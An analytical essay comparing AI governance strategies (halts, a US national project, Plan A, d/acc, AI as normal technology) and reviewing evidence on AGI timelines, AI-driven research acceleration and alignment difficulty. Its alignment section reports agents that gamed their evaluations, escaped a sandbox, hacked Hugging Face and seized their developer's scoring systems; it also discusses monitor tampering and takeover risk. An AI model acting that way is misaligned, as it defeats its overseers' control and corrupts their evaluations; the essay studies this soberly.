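*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways governments might respond to AI. It covers what would make each one viable, what could go wrong and what a successful outcome would look like, and it lists about 400 research questions. Barnett and Scher, who both work at MIRI, think AI smarter than the smartest humans might arrive in the 2020s or 2030s.

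They favour building an off switch, their term for the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping dangerous AI development everywhere. A halt would require a later decision to use it. They argue that even people who doubt the danger of misalignment should want the off switch, because it would also help against terrorism and instability between states. Building it first would let governments start inspections before they agreed on a halt. But it would also create the kind of standby machinery that Bostrom called turnkey totalitarianism, so the safeguards would have to be built alongside it.

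Under a US national project, the American government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide. Barnett and Scher list seven things it would have to do:

- keep its lead over other countries
- keep advanced AI away from terrorists
- avoid war
- overcome any limits on hardware or software
- avoid losing control of its own systems
- turn its technical lead into a decisive advantage
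- prevent a seizure of power at home.

If each of the seven had an independent 90 per cent chance of success, the project would achieve all of them only 48 per cent of the time.

Under the light-touch response, governments leave AI development to companies, much as they do today. Barnett and Scher have seen no credible story in which this lasts, because governments will want more control once AI matters to their armies and economies. They also expect companies to release very capable models openly, which would help anyone trying to make a biological weapon.

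The remaining possibility is that countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage, as in the theory of mutual assured AI malfunction. This requires each project's security to be strong enough to keep terrorists out but weak enough for rival governments to see inside and interfere. That balance is difficult to maintain because a country could upset it just by protecting its laboratories better, and rivals would lose sight of AI projects that no longer needed thousands of advanced chips.

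Barnett and Scher rate the halt as low-risk for loss of control, misuse and war. They rate the national project as high-risk for loss of control, war and a harmful lock-in, such as a lasting global dictatorship. These are their own judgements, and they advocate a halt. Even so, they rate the halt's risk of a harmful lock-in as medium, the same as for the light-touch and sabotage scenarios, which implies that a halt would protect humanity's survival much more than its liberty.

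### From 512 combinations to ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations wrote *The future of AI* so that policymakers could test their plans against very different futures. It contains five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI progress is fast or gradual, and whether one developer dominates or many compete.

CFG began with 25 factors that could change important decisions, reduced them to nine that were as independent as possible, and turned each into a yes-or-no question. One is whether AI can make AI research at least three times as fast. Another is whether at least twenty countries or regions, including America, China and the EU, have signed a binding agreement to restrict advanced AI. The nine questions have 512 (2⁹) possible combinations of answers. Planners call this technique morphological analysis.

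CFG then discarded combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. For example, it ruled out cases without a treaty where one developer is at least a year ahead of everyone else but the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. This assumes that the front-runner isn't Chinese. CFG also excluded an arms race without automated AI research, because it thought governments would not otherwise treat AI as a top security priority. Applied literally, CFG's four example rules would leave 210 combinations. The team grouped the remaining combinations into a few broad stories and asked outside experts to look for gaps.

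Another rule removes futures in which powerful open models cause no large-scale harm. CFG did not think these futures were unlikely, but considered misuse more relevant to policy. This is reasonable for testing plans, but it means that the share of scenarios that end badly is not an estimate of the probability of a bad outcome.

In the scenario called *Plateau*, developers run short of good training data and progress levels off by late 2026. The leading company makes one last, enormous training run. In one ending, the run disappoints, investors pull out, and AI becomes a cheap and useful tool that people have time to get used to. In the other, it succeeds, and four months later a rival openly releases a comparable model with protections against malicious retraining. Researchers break the protections in December 2027, and criminals use the altered model to attack businesses and local governments.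 In 2028 America, the EU and China ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but nobody can recall the copies already in circulation.

In this ending, cooperation comes after the damage and covers little more than the problem that caused it. In the happier ending, countries get by with better security and voluntary rules on biological safety.

In *Big AI*, a few companies control capable AI agents, and in one ending they become too powerful for even governments to challenge. The other scenarios explore diplomacy, an arms race and a rapid takeoff. CFG treats a treaty as one of the factors that distinguish these futures, but doesn't say that one is necessary in general. More broadly, it recommends strengthening cybersecurity, the economy and public institutions, because it thinks even today's AI would disrupt society once enough people used it.

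### Tools and defences

The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial uses of new technology, describes two hopeful exploratory scenarios for 2035 in its *AI Pathways* project (2025). One resembles Aguirre's proposal for tool AI. The other follows defensive acceleration, or d/acc, an idea from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. In that scenario, many groups build technologies that make attacks harder, such as secure software and early detection of epidemics, and no group gains control over the others.

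The tool AI future needs much more cooperation than the defensive acceleration future. Tool AI is safe only if nobody builds the autonomous systems that everyone else has given up, so it probably needs enforceable limits eventually. Under defensive acceleration, a city can improve its ventilation or fix its software without asking a rival to do the same.

The weakness of defensive acceleration is that defence may be harder than attack. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about it for this reason, with biological weapons as their main example. Better defences against criminals would also do little to stop an intelligence explosion inside a company. Defensive acceleration therefore looks most useful where AI progress is gradual and the main danger is misuse, as in CFG's second *Plateau* ending. It is also a sensible addition to a treaty, because the defences would remain if the treaty failed.

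### No corridor at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea that humanity has to find a narrow path. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world profoundly, but over decades and under human control.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of AI methods from the development of products and the spread of those products through society. Researchers may invent methods very quickly, but companies, hospitals and courts still have to reorganise their work before they gain much. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric power because their owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. Safety rules slow adoption further in fields such as medicine, where mistakes can kill people.

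Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. An AI system's power depends partly on the access people give it, so its operators can limit its permissions, audit its work and install automatic cut-offs, as they do with other complex machinery. On this view, accidents and abuses will happen, some of them serious, but people will be able to learn from them and correct course, so society faces no single deadline by which it must have the right institutions or lose everything. Narrow-corridor scenarios, by contrast, depend on the corridor being hard to re-enter once society has left it.

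Narayanan and Kapoor think treaties to restrict AI could themselves do harm. Restrictions would be hard to enforce because the knowledge needed to build AI is widespread and costs keep falling. They would also leave the world dependent on a few providers, and a failure at one could affect everybody. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience instead, with many developers, stronger defences in places that attackers might target, and better evidence about how people use AI.

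In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Alexander replied for the AI Futures Project that doctors, lawyers and programmers already use AI without waiting for their institutions to adapt. A more serious difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor is that an intelligence explosion would begin inside AI companies, which can adopt their own tools immediately, so slow change in hospitals would not delay it. They can answer that research has bottlenecks too, such as the time needed to run experiments and gather real-world data. Their case depends much more on this answer than on the history of electricity.

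In a guide to their views later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor stressed that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They also wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) with members of the *AI 2027* team. The two sides agreed that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if somebody built and deployed it in the near future, that alignment remains unsolved, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Narayanan and Kapoor's denial of a corridor therefore seems to depend on AI progress being slow enough that ordinary institutions may cope. They have much less reason to reject special measures if strong AGI comes soon.

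### Three strategies and two unknowns

Many of these disagreements come down to how hard alignment is and how soon transformative AI will arrive. One comparison of governance strategies varies both and asks which of three broad approaches works best:

- Under strategic advantage, America or a group of allies takes over its AI companies, races to build aligned AI and uses its lead to protect the world.
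- Under cooperative development, national and international rules favour trustworthy developers, who build protective AI systems and spread them widely.
- Under a global moratorium, governments pause AI development above some level of capability to gain time.

Plan A mixes the last two, since it puts an international ceiling on capabilities but keeps many developers and wide access. The preferred strategies are roughly these:

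| Alignment | About 3 years left | Up to 5 years | 5 to 20 years | More than 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | Moratorium | Strategic advantage | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |
| **Moderate** | Moratorium | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Cooperative development with stronger checks, or strategic advantage | Cooperative development |
| **Very hard** | Moratorium | Moratorium | Moratorium | Cooperative development |

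If alignment is easy and there is plenty of time, ordinary regulation can keep up, and cooperative development concentrates the least power. When time is shorter, rivals have stronger reasons to cheat, so it may be safer for one responsible country to get far ahead, as long as its AI does what the country intends. If alignment is very hard, it doesn't matter who wins, because nobody could control the result. More than twenty years might be enough to solve alignment even if it is very hard. With only about three years, a moratorium looks best even if alignment is easy, because society would have no time to prepare for misuse and upheaval.

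The comparison assumes that all three strategies are possible and that the reader has no initial preference among them. It ranks the moratorium as the hardest to achieve, which is a serious problem in the left-hand column, where governments most need a moratorium and have the least time to develop the inspections it would need to work.

Suppose a government expects transformative AI in four years and thinks alignment is easy. The recommended strategy in the table is strategic advantage. Let *p* be the chance that the government is wrong and alignment is very hard. To use invented figures, suppose a race ends well 80 per cent of the time if alignment is easy and 5 per cent of the time if it is very hard, while a moratorium ends well half the time regardless, because it may collapse. The race then has a 0.8 − 0.75*p* chance of ending well, so the moratorium is better if *p* is above 40 per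 cent. A government could therefore think alignment is probably easy and still have a better chance with a moratorium.

The government should also consider how easily it could switch strategies later. It could move from cooperative development to a moratorium by tightening the rules, or to a race if cooperation failed. But once it had started a race, its rivals would have little reason to trust an offer to cooperate. This favours trying cooperation for a year or so, unless the government would lose the lead it needs by waiting.

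Suppose another government expects transformative AI in fifteen years and thinks alignment is very hard. The government helps arrange a moratorium, and after ten years researchers have made enough progress that alignment looks only moderately hard. The government would now like to switch to cooperative development, as *A Narrow Path* eventually intends. But chip makers have kept improving their chips. If performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years, developers can now buy sixteen times as much computing power for the same money.

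The moratorium has therefore made alignment easier but may have shortened the time left once development resumes. If that time is only about three years, the table's recommended strategy is another moratorium. Governments could avoid this outcome by limiting chip production during the halt, or by letting capabilities rise only slowly afterwards.

### Where the camps agree

*Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, RAND Corporation, March 2026) looks for an aim that people on different sides could share. It identifies two interdependent conditions for humanity to benefit from AI. People must be able to live alongside AI systems while keeping meaningful control over their own lives, and relations between rival powers must stay stable enough for anyone to build a society where that is possible.

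Nearly all the frameworks are compatible with these aims. *AI 2027* describes how people could lose control to a misaligned AI or a small committee. MIRI wants an off switch so that humanity can still decide to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay in control and want policies that help people do so.

The agreement also bears on diplomacy. Yuan (2026), who introduced a Chinese translation of the RAND paper, highlights its claim that neither America nor China wants to lose the power to decide its own future. If both governments believe this, they have a reason to talk even though neither trusts the other.

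The camps disagree about what would keep the world stable. MIRI wants a treaty with inspectors, supporters of a US national project rely on American dominance, and Narayanan and Kapoor rely mostly on competition, regulation and resilience. The shared interest that Yuan highlights is a reason against the national project, because China would no longer determine its own future if America could overrule it at will. The choice between a treaty and resilience depends instead on whether AI progress will be slow enough for people to correct their mistakes.

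In the comparison below, "varies" means that a framework's branches differ, and "unstated" means that it sets no value.

| Framework | Date of AGI | Speed of takeoff | Alignment difficulty | Leading developers | Dependence on large compute | Role of monitoring | Role of cooperation | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | July 2027 | Months | Hard | One leader, rivals 3–9 months behind | High | Mostly inside the company | Early talks fail; AI systems shape later deals | Forecast |
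| 2026 variant | 2027 | Months | Slightly easier than in *AI 2027* | Three American companies within a month | High | AI systems test each other; inspectors enforce the treaty | Late treaty, partly shaped by misaligned AI | Exploratory |
| Barnett and Scher | 2020s or 2030s | Unstated | Very hard | Varies | High at present | Essential to a halt or to sabotage | Essential to a halt | Exploratory, with a recommendation |
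| CFG | Varies; none in the first *Plateau* ending | Varies | Varies | One or many | Varies | Unstated as a separate factor | Varies | Exploratory |
| Foresight Institute | Tool AI avoids it; d/acc unstated | Gradual | Tool AI limits autonomy; d/acc unstated | Many in d/acc | Unstated | Checks on autonomy, or early warning of attacks | Strong for tool AI, looser for d/acc | Exploratory |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Reject AGI as a useful milestone | Decades to spread | Mainly a problem of control in use | Many | Falling | Evidence about use and accidents | Ordinary regulation | Forecast and prescriptive |
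| Three strategies | About 3 to over 30 years away | Usually slower if AGI is later | Easy to impossible | Depends on strategy | High for a moratorium | Strictest under a moratorium | Low for strategic advantage, high for the others | Exploratory |
| *AI 2040*, Plan A | Expert level by the mid-2030s | Slow until 2040 | Hard, but solvable in about a decade | Many companies | High | Essential | Essential | Prescriptive |
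| *A Narrow Path* | None during the 20-year halt | Blocked | Unsolved | One international laboratory | High | Licences and inspections | National laws, then a treaty | Prescriptive |
| Aguirre | None while the limits hold | Blocked | Needs very strong guarantees | Many makers of tools | High | Chips report their use | Global limits | Prescriptive |
| Scher and colleagues | None during the halt | Blocked | Very hard | None at the frontier | High, but falling as algorithms improve | Essential | America and China must agree | Prescriptive |

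## Which assumptions matter most, and what supports them?

Plan A and the proposed halts share four assumptions: that AGI will come soon, that AI could sharply accelerate AI research, that alignment is hard but solvable with more time, and that frontier AI will keep needing large, visible data centres. Most of the best evidence on these assumptions dates from the second half of 2026, and some of it comes from inside the AI companies.

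### How soon could AGI arrive?

If AGI is several decades away, governments can test inspections and negotiate slowly, but voters will be less willing to pay for protection against such distant dangers. The dangers would still arrive eventually. The assumption can also fail because AGI might arrive before Plan A's agreement starts in 2029.

The AI Futures Project now thinks this quite possible. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed AI development. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. These are three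 different events:

| Milestone | Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Kokotajlo's median in April: mid-2028 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | All the forecasters in November: probably 2027 |
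| Top-expert-dominating AI | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

Top-expert-dominating AI comes closest to AGI. The superhuman researcher matters because an intelligence explosion could then continue without human researchers.

The forecasts have changed quickly, in one case moving three years earlier. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given only about a 4 per cent chance to the kind of acceleration that changed their minds. The largest single influence was a METR report on Anthropic, published five days earlier. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had hurried and that their modelling might contain errors. A disappointing report could push the forecasts back again.

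The forecasters have also had trouble finding a good method. Their earlier model relied on METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows what horizon would amount to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. For example, if AI makes engineers 100% faster today and that gain doubles every six months, they will be 1,600% faster in two years, or 17 times as fast as without AI. But the forecasters still have to guess how large a speed-up corresponds to full automation.

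The writer Ramez Naam makes the best case for later dates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their AI succeeds at tasks their own staff give it. Naam calculates from these data that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The task lengths projected from benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam thinks benchmarks overstate AI's abilities because they consist of tasks that a computer can mark, whereas real research is messier.

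A 40-fold gap would not delay AGI for long if AI were improving as fast at real tasks as on benchmarks. It amounts to a little over five doublings, which would take less than two years if the horizon doubled every four months. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. That is a short period, though, and staff may have given AI harder jobs as it improved.

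Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He argues that a good plan should work if the crucial events come this soon, and still work if they come later. Plan A copes well with a later date but badly with one this soon.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

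Without a sharp acceleration in AI progress, a company slightly ahead could not turn its lead into dominance within months. A hidden project would have less to gain, and governments could study each new system before a much stronger one appeared.

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed researchers and saw test scores for unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. From those figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which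 is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

Some well-informed people had expected a much smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors).

Anthropic's public report in August had been more cautious, describing a substantial speed-up from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version put the central estimate just below a twofold speed-up and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The August and November assessments are therefore closer than they seem. METR's staff agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section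 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports an acceleration by a factor of 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis, and of 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Naam adds that some of Anthropic's public gains came from catching up with its rivals. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but the other inputs could include staff, data and computing power for experiments.

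New techniques can also produce a burst of progress without AI having done the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to past data and checked how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Three of four capability measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models, systems that work through a problem in writing before they answer. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably played a large part in the progress of late 2025.

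Self-reported gains are much larger than METR's estimate. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said its latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, but Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the answers very weak evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used Anthropic's claim that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 to infer that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. His inference assumes each line of code is as useful as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. Respondents to a survey that METR (2026) published in May thought AI made them three times as fast but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2.

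AI could make individuals 12 times as fast at some of their work while only doubling the company's pace. If it makes researchers 12 times as fast at 55 per cent of a project and doesn't help with the rest, they finish about twice as fast. Even instant help with that 55 per cent would make them only 2.2 times as fast. Going any faster would require speeding up the remaining work, such as deciding which experiments are worth running. METR found that AI at Anthropic still mostly assists people, although there were signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

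Whether this leads to an intelligence explosion depends on two opposing effects. Better AI does more research, but further improvements become harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months and each later doubling takes *k* times as long as the one before. If *k* is 0.8, five doublings take 40 months, and even an unlimited number would take no more than five years, so some other limit would have to stop the process. If *k* is 1.2, five doublings take 89 months and progress keeps slowing. A measured doubling of the pace shows that AI is helping now, but it isn't enough to work out *k*.

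METR saw no strong diminishing returns, and no shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, which is some evidence for a low *k*. But its assessment of the bottlenecks changed several times during the eleven weeks, and Anthropic cut from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other developers go faster, but accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check.

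AI self-improvement will probably level off eventually, but that could happen long after AI has overtaken people. An essay in the magazine Persuasion argues that self-improvement cannot run away because virtually all real processes reach an equilibrium. Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the OpenAI Foundation's board, also expects an eventual slowdown, but he says in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) that there is no real evidence it will happen in the next four years.

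METR's experience suggests that Plan A's ban on intelligence explosions would be hard to enforce. Even with unusually good access, evaluators could say only that the acceleration was probably between 1.3 and 3 times. Inspectors who had to keep progress at its ordinary pace would need a more precise measure, or a limit low enough to allow for large errors.

### Would more time solve alignment?

The extra years that these plans provide are most valuable if alignment is hard but can be solved in the time an agreement might last. If alignment is easy, developers don't need those years, and if nobody can solve it in that time, a managed slowdown only delays the disaster.

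The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the most prominent evidence that alignment is hard. Paul Christiano discussed it in three lectures in November. He helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI on people's judgements of its answers. El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) summarises his account:

1. OpenAI was testing new models in an isolated environment, and the AI agents found that cheating was the fastest way to complete their tasks.
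2. They worked out that they would lose points if the evaluators noticed.
3. They got onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face to learn more about how OpenAI was evaluating them.
4. In less than a week, they had taken control of parts of OpenAI's own systems and were giving themselves high scores.

Christiano thinks this followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. He blames the way developers train AI. They reward high scores, and punishing cheating sometimes teaches the models to hide it better. He worries that the same fault in the systems of 2028 could lead to a permanent loss of control.

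Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* is more hopeful about current AI, arguing that its failures are "bounded". A model may cheat at its task or pursue it too eagerly, but it doesn't secretly work towards an unrelated goal. On this view, developers can use one AI system to monitor another, because two systems with different tasks have no shared goal to collude over.

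The July agents fit this description in one respect, since they were trying to get a better score on the test. But they got it by seizing control of the evaluation. Adding monitors helps only if the systems they watch can't tamper with them, so this kind of oversight depends on computer security as well as the monitors' honesty.

A stronger system might also stop short of a takeover. Mowshowitz suggests in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* that it might collect its reward and lose interest, decide that further steps were too risky, or give itself away while people could still respond. Nobody has shown that developers can rely on any of these outcomes.

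The Windows on Theory essay also argues that misalignment will probably either grow or shrink as AI helps to build its successors, because it would take a coincidence for it to stay the same. If each generation has 90 per cent of the previous one's misalignment, about a third of the original amount remains after ten generations, while at 110 per cent there is 2.6 times as much. The writer is optimistic that developers can make misalignment shrink through execution and investment, without new discoveries. If so, a slowdown would help by giving them time to do the work properly.

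Christiano has less faith in existing methods. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he predicts that reinforcement learning from human feedback will probably break down at some point. His organisation, the Alignment Research Center, is working on an alternative, but he puts its chance of success closer to 10 per cent than to 50. Progress may also become harder to measure, since research in METR's *Notes* found that recent models increasingly distinguish alignment tests from tests of ability.

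AI's recent progress in mathematics is more encouraging. Christiano argues that mathematical advances made with AI in October 2026 surpassed those of the previous decade. Plan A's best case ends with AI whose safety people can prove, which would probably take a great deal of new mathematics. But much alignment research produces nothing as easy to check as a proof, and METR measured Anthropic's acceleration on well-specified tasks. AI may therefore speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. If so, governments would need to hold capabilities back more firmly for the extra years to be useful.

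Christiano's estimates of the risk of an AI takeover depend on how fast developers go. He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals make the important decisions on Earth and people can no longer stop them. He thinks the chance would be about 50 per cent if developers built AI as quickly and easily as possible. He hopes the actual risk is much lower because they will take more care, but still considers it exceptionally high. In his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he put the risk over the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He also put the chance of superintelligence within that year at about one in three if nobody slows down.

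He acknowledges that he has no quantitative model or comparable past events to base these numbers on. Other people might say 10 or 90 per cent. The estimates are an experienced researcher's judgement, so they are weak evidence about the exact size of the risk. He is clearer in recommending a pause in progress on frontier algorithms until security and alignment are ready, which makes sense only if he thinks the extra time would help.

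### Will frontier AI stay in large data centres?

Counting chips can reveal dangerous AI development only if that development requires many chips. If people could develop frontier AI on ordinary computers, most of the verification methods in Plan A and MIRI's draft would be useless.

Computing power is now concentrated, which supports the assumption, and automating research may strengthen it. When AI does most of the research, the number of researchers depends on the number of chips, so a hidden project with one two-hundredth of the open projects' computing power could run only about one two-hundredth as many AI researchers. Talented human staff would make up for less of this shortage than they do today.

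A similar gap separates AI companies from their customers. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates very loosely that the companies use their AI with 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do, and can therefore do much more with the same models.

METR's findings also raise a problem for monitoring. If progress has doubled without faster growth in training compute, developers may be getting more from each operation. If all of the acceleration came from better algorithms, the yearly gain from algorithms would rise from about threefold to 36-fold on the Centre for Future Generations' lowest estimates. A model as capable as one trained at MIRI's upper compute threshold could then be trained below the lower threshold after about fifteen months, instead of four years. This is an extreme case based on one company, and some of the improvements may work only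 at large scale, but it suggests that thresholds could become ineffective much sooner than their designers expect.

Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, just fits in the memory of thirteen H100s. MIRI's draft doesn't require owners to declare a cluster of sixteen H100s. Inspectors could therefore find someone training a frontier model but miss someone running a stolen or openly published one.

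Theft is probably the quickest way for this assumption to fail. Christiano thinks that if a company built very powerful AI and delayed its release for safety reasons, there is a good chance somebody would steal the system or the methods behind it. Mowshowitz's account of the interview adds that it seems impossible to protect a model's weights from a hostile state once the model runs on commercial cloud computers around the world. A company might have some chance of protecting a model it used only internally. This is a problem for Plan A, which keeps weights secret while letting customers everywhere use the systems.

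A thief with few chips could run some copies of a stolen model, but not the millions that an intelligence explosion might require. Those few copies might still be enough for a cyberattack or for advice on making a pathogen. The Windows on Theory essay similarly argues that because openly published models are steadily improving, developers will not always be able to block dangerous biological advice. It suggests using restrictions to gain time for better vaccines, protective equipment and virus detection.

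### Which assumptions would change the strategy?

The need for a narrow corridor depends most on whether AI can sharply accelerate AI research. Without that acceleration, competitors could catch up with a leader, and people could learn from failures in one generation of AI before the next was much stronger, so ordinary regulation and better defences might be enough. A later arrival of AGI would not have the same effect if an intelligence explosion still followed. If alignment were easy, the danger of losing control of AI would be much smaller, but the winner of a race could still become a despot.

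The corridor would close if people could develop frontier AI on small, hidden computers. Governments could then prevent it only through the kind of surveillance of private life that Bostrom describes, which would put liberty at risk. If alignment proved unsolvable, Plan A would have no safe ending, though a permanent halt might still work as long as chips remained easy to monitor. If AGI arrived in 2027, Plan A's timetable would be impossible, and governments would have only months to arrange a slowdown.

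If better algorithms explain much of the doubling that METR found, the corridor is becoming both more necessary and harder to stay in. Governments would have more reason to make an agreement, but less time before they could no longer enforce it by counting chips alone.

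## How likely is such a path?

Plan A's authors don't expect it to happen. Friedman reports that individual authors give it a 3 to 15 per cent chance of occurring. "Occurring" could mean that governments adopt the plan, or that they adopt it and it works. If it means adoption alone, these estimates leave out the roughly even chance that the deal collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years. With that risk included, the chance that the deal begins and is still in good condition in its tenth year would be about 2 to 8 per cent.

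These odds are for one plan. A halt, or a slowdown that began with American rules, would also be a cooperative path, so the chance that some cooperative path succeeds must be higher.

The value of working on a plan depends on how far the work raises its chances and how much good the plan would do, so a low probability alone doesn't settle where to put the effort. One commenter on Plan A argued that its chances were too low to be worth thinking about. He would rather persuade the largest companies, one at a time, to delay and spend more on safety. To use invented figures, suppose a campaign raises the chance of Plan A from 5 to 8 per cent, and the plan would cut the risk of catastrophe by 35 percentage points. The campaign then lowers the risk by about one point. A campaign that raises the chance of modest company rules from 40 to 60 per cent would also lower the risk by one point if those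 rules cut it by 5 points.

### Multiplying the conditions

If five independent conditions are each 70 per cent likely, the chance that all of them hold is 17 per cent. If each is 90 per cent likely, the chance is 59 per cent. Two people who disagree moderately about each condition can therefore disagree greatly about the chance that all five hold.

Multiplying the separate probabilities is misleading when one event could change several conditions at once. Suppose there is an even chance of an AI crisis that frightens both governments, and each condition has a 90 per cent chance of holding after a crisis and a 50 per cent chance without one. Each condition still has a 70 per cent chance overall, but the chance that all five hold is now 31 per cent, nearly twice the 17 per cent that multiplication gives.

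A crisis could also do harm. An accident that made Washington and Beijing more afraid of AI might make them more suspicious of each other too, especially if each blamed the other.

| Assumption | Chance that all five conditions hold |
|---|---|
| Each has a 70% chance, independently | 17% |
| Each has a 90% chance, independently | 59% |
| An even chance of a crisis: 90% each with it, 50% each without it | 31% |
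| A crisis has happened; it raised four conditions to 90% but cut willingness to sign to 30% | 20% |

One sceptic who commented on Plan A named in advance the events that would win his support for an international agreement: economic growth from AI of more than 10 per cent a year, unemployment from AI above 20 per cent, a security threat far worse than any so far, or an AI agent that broke out of its confinement and secretly copied itself elsewhere. The attack on Hugging Face met at least the first part of the last condition, since an AI agent broke out of its confinement. Such commitments are useful because they make it harder to explain away the evidence later. But the economic conditions might be met too late, since an intelligence explosion inside a few companies could begin well before growth reached 10 per cent.

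The number of conditions depends partly on how the plan is described. A critic can make almost any plan look hopeless by dividing it into small enough steps. If each step is given a 90 per cent chance and the chances are multiplied, ten steps have a 35 per cent chance of all succeeding, and twenty have a 12 per cent chance. The remedy is to estimate the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones have succeeded. For example, two governments that had already signed a treaty would be far more likely to pass domestic limits than the same governments are today.

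There may also be more than one route, which would improve the odds that at least one succeeds, but real routes share obstacles, and this reduces the gain. If three routes each had an independent 10 per cent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 27 per cent. Suppose instead that all three need an American government willing to restrain its own companies, which has a 30 per cent chance, and that each route then has an independent one-in-three chance of working. Each route still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 21 per cent. Adding more routes with the same requirement can never raise it above 30 per cent.

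### Testing a policy by writing its story

The AI Futures Project argues that anyone who favours a policy should try to write a detailed and plausible story in which it succeeds, a method it calls "scenario scrutiny". The project expects most writers to find this difficult and to notice that their plan is less likely to work than it seemed, or that it has unpleasant side effects its supporters hadn't admitted. It thinks people rarely do the exercise because scrutinising their own policy turns up embarrassing problems, while scrutinising a rival's takes a lot of work for little rhetorical gain.

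Writing a scenario year by year can expose problems that a one-page summary of a policy could leave out. For example, suppose two countries sign a treaty that only limits the computing power used to train any one model. In the first year both declare their data centres without trouble. By the third year factories have made many more chips, which companies use to serve customers. In the fourth year a new president leaves the treaty, and the race restarts with several times as much computing power as before. The scenario's writer now has to change the treaty. Governments could restrict chip production, as in Plan A*, or arrange to destroy the extra chips, as in Plan A.

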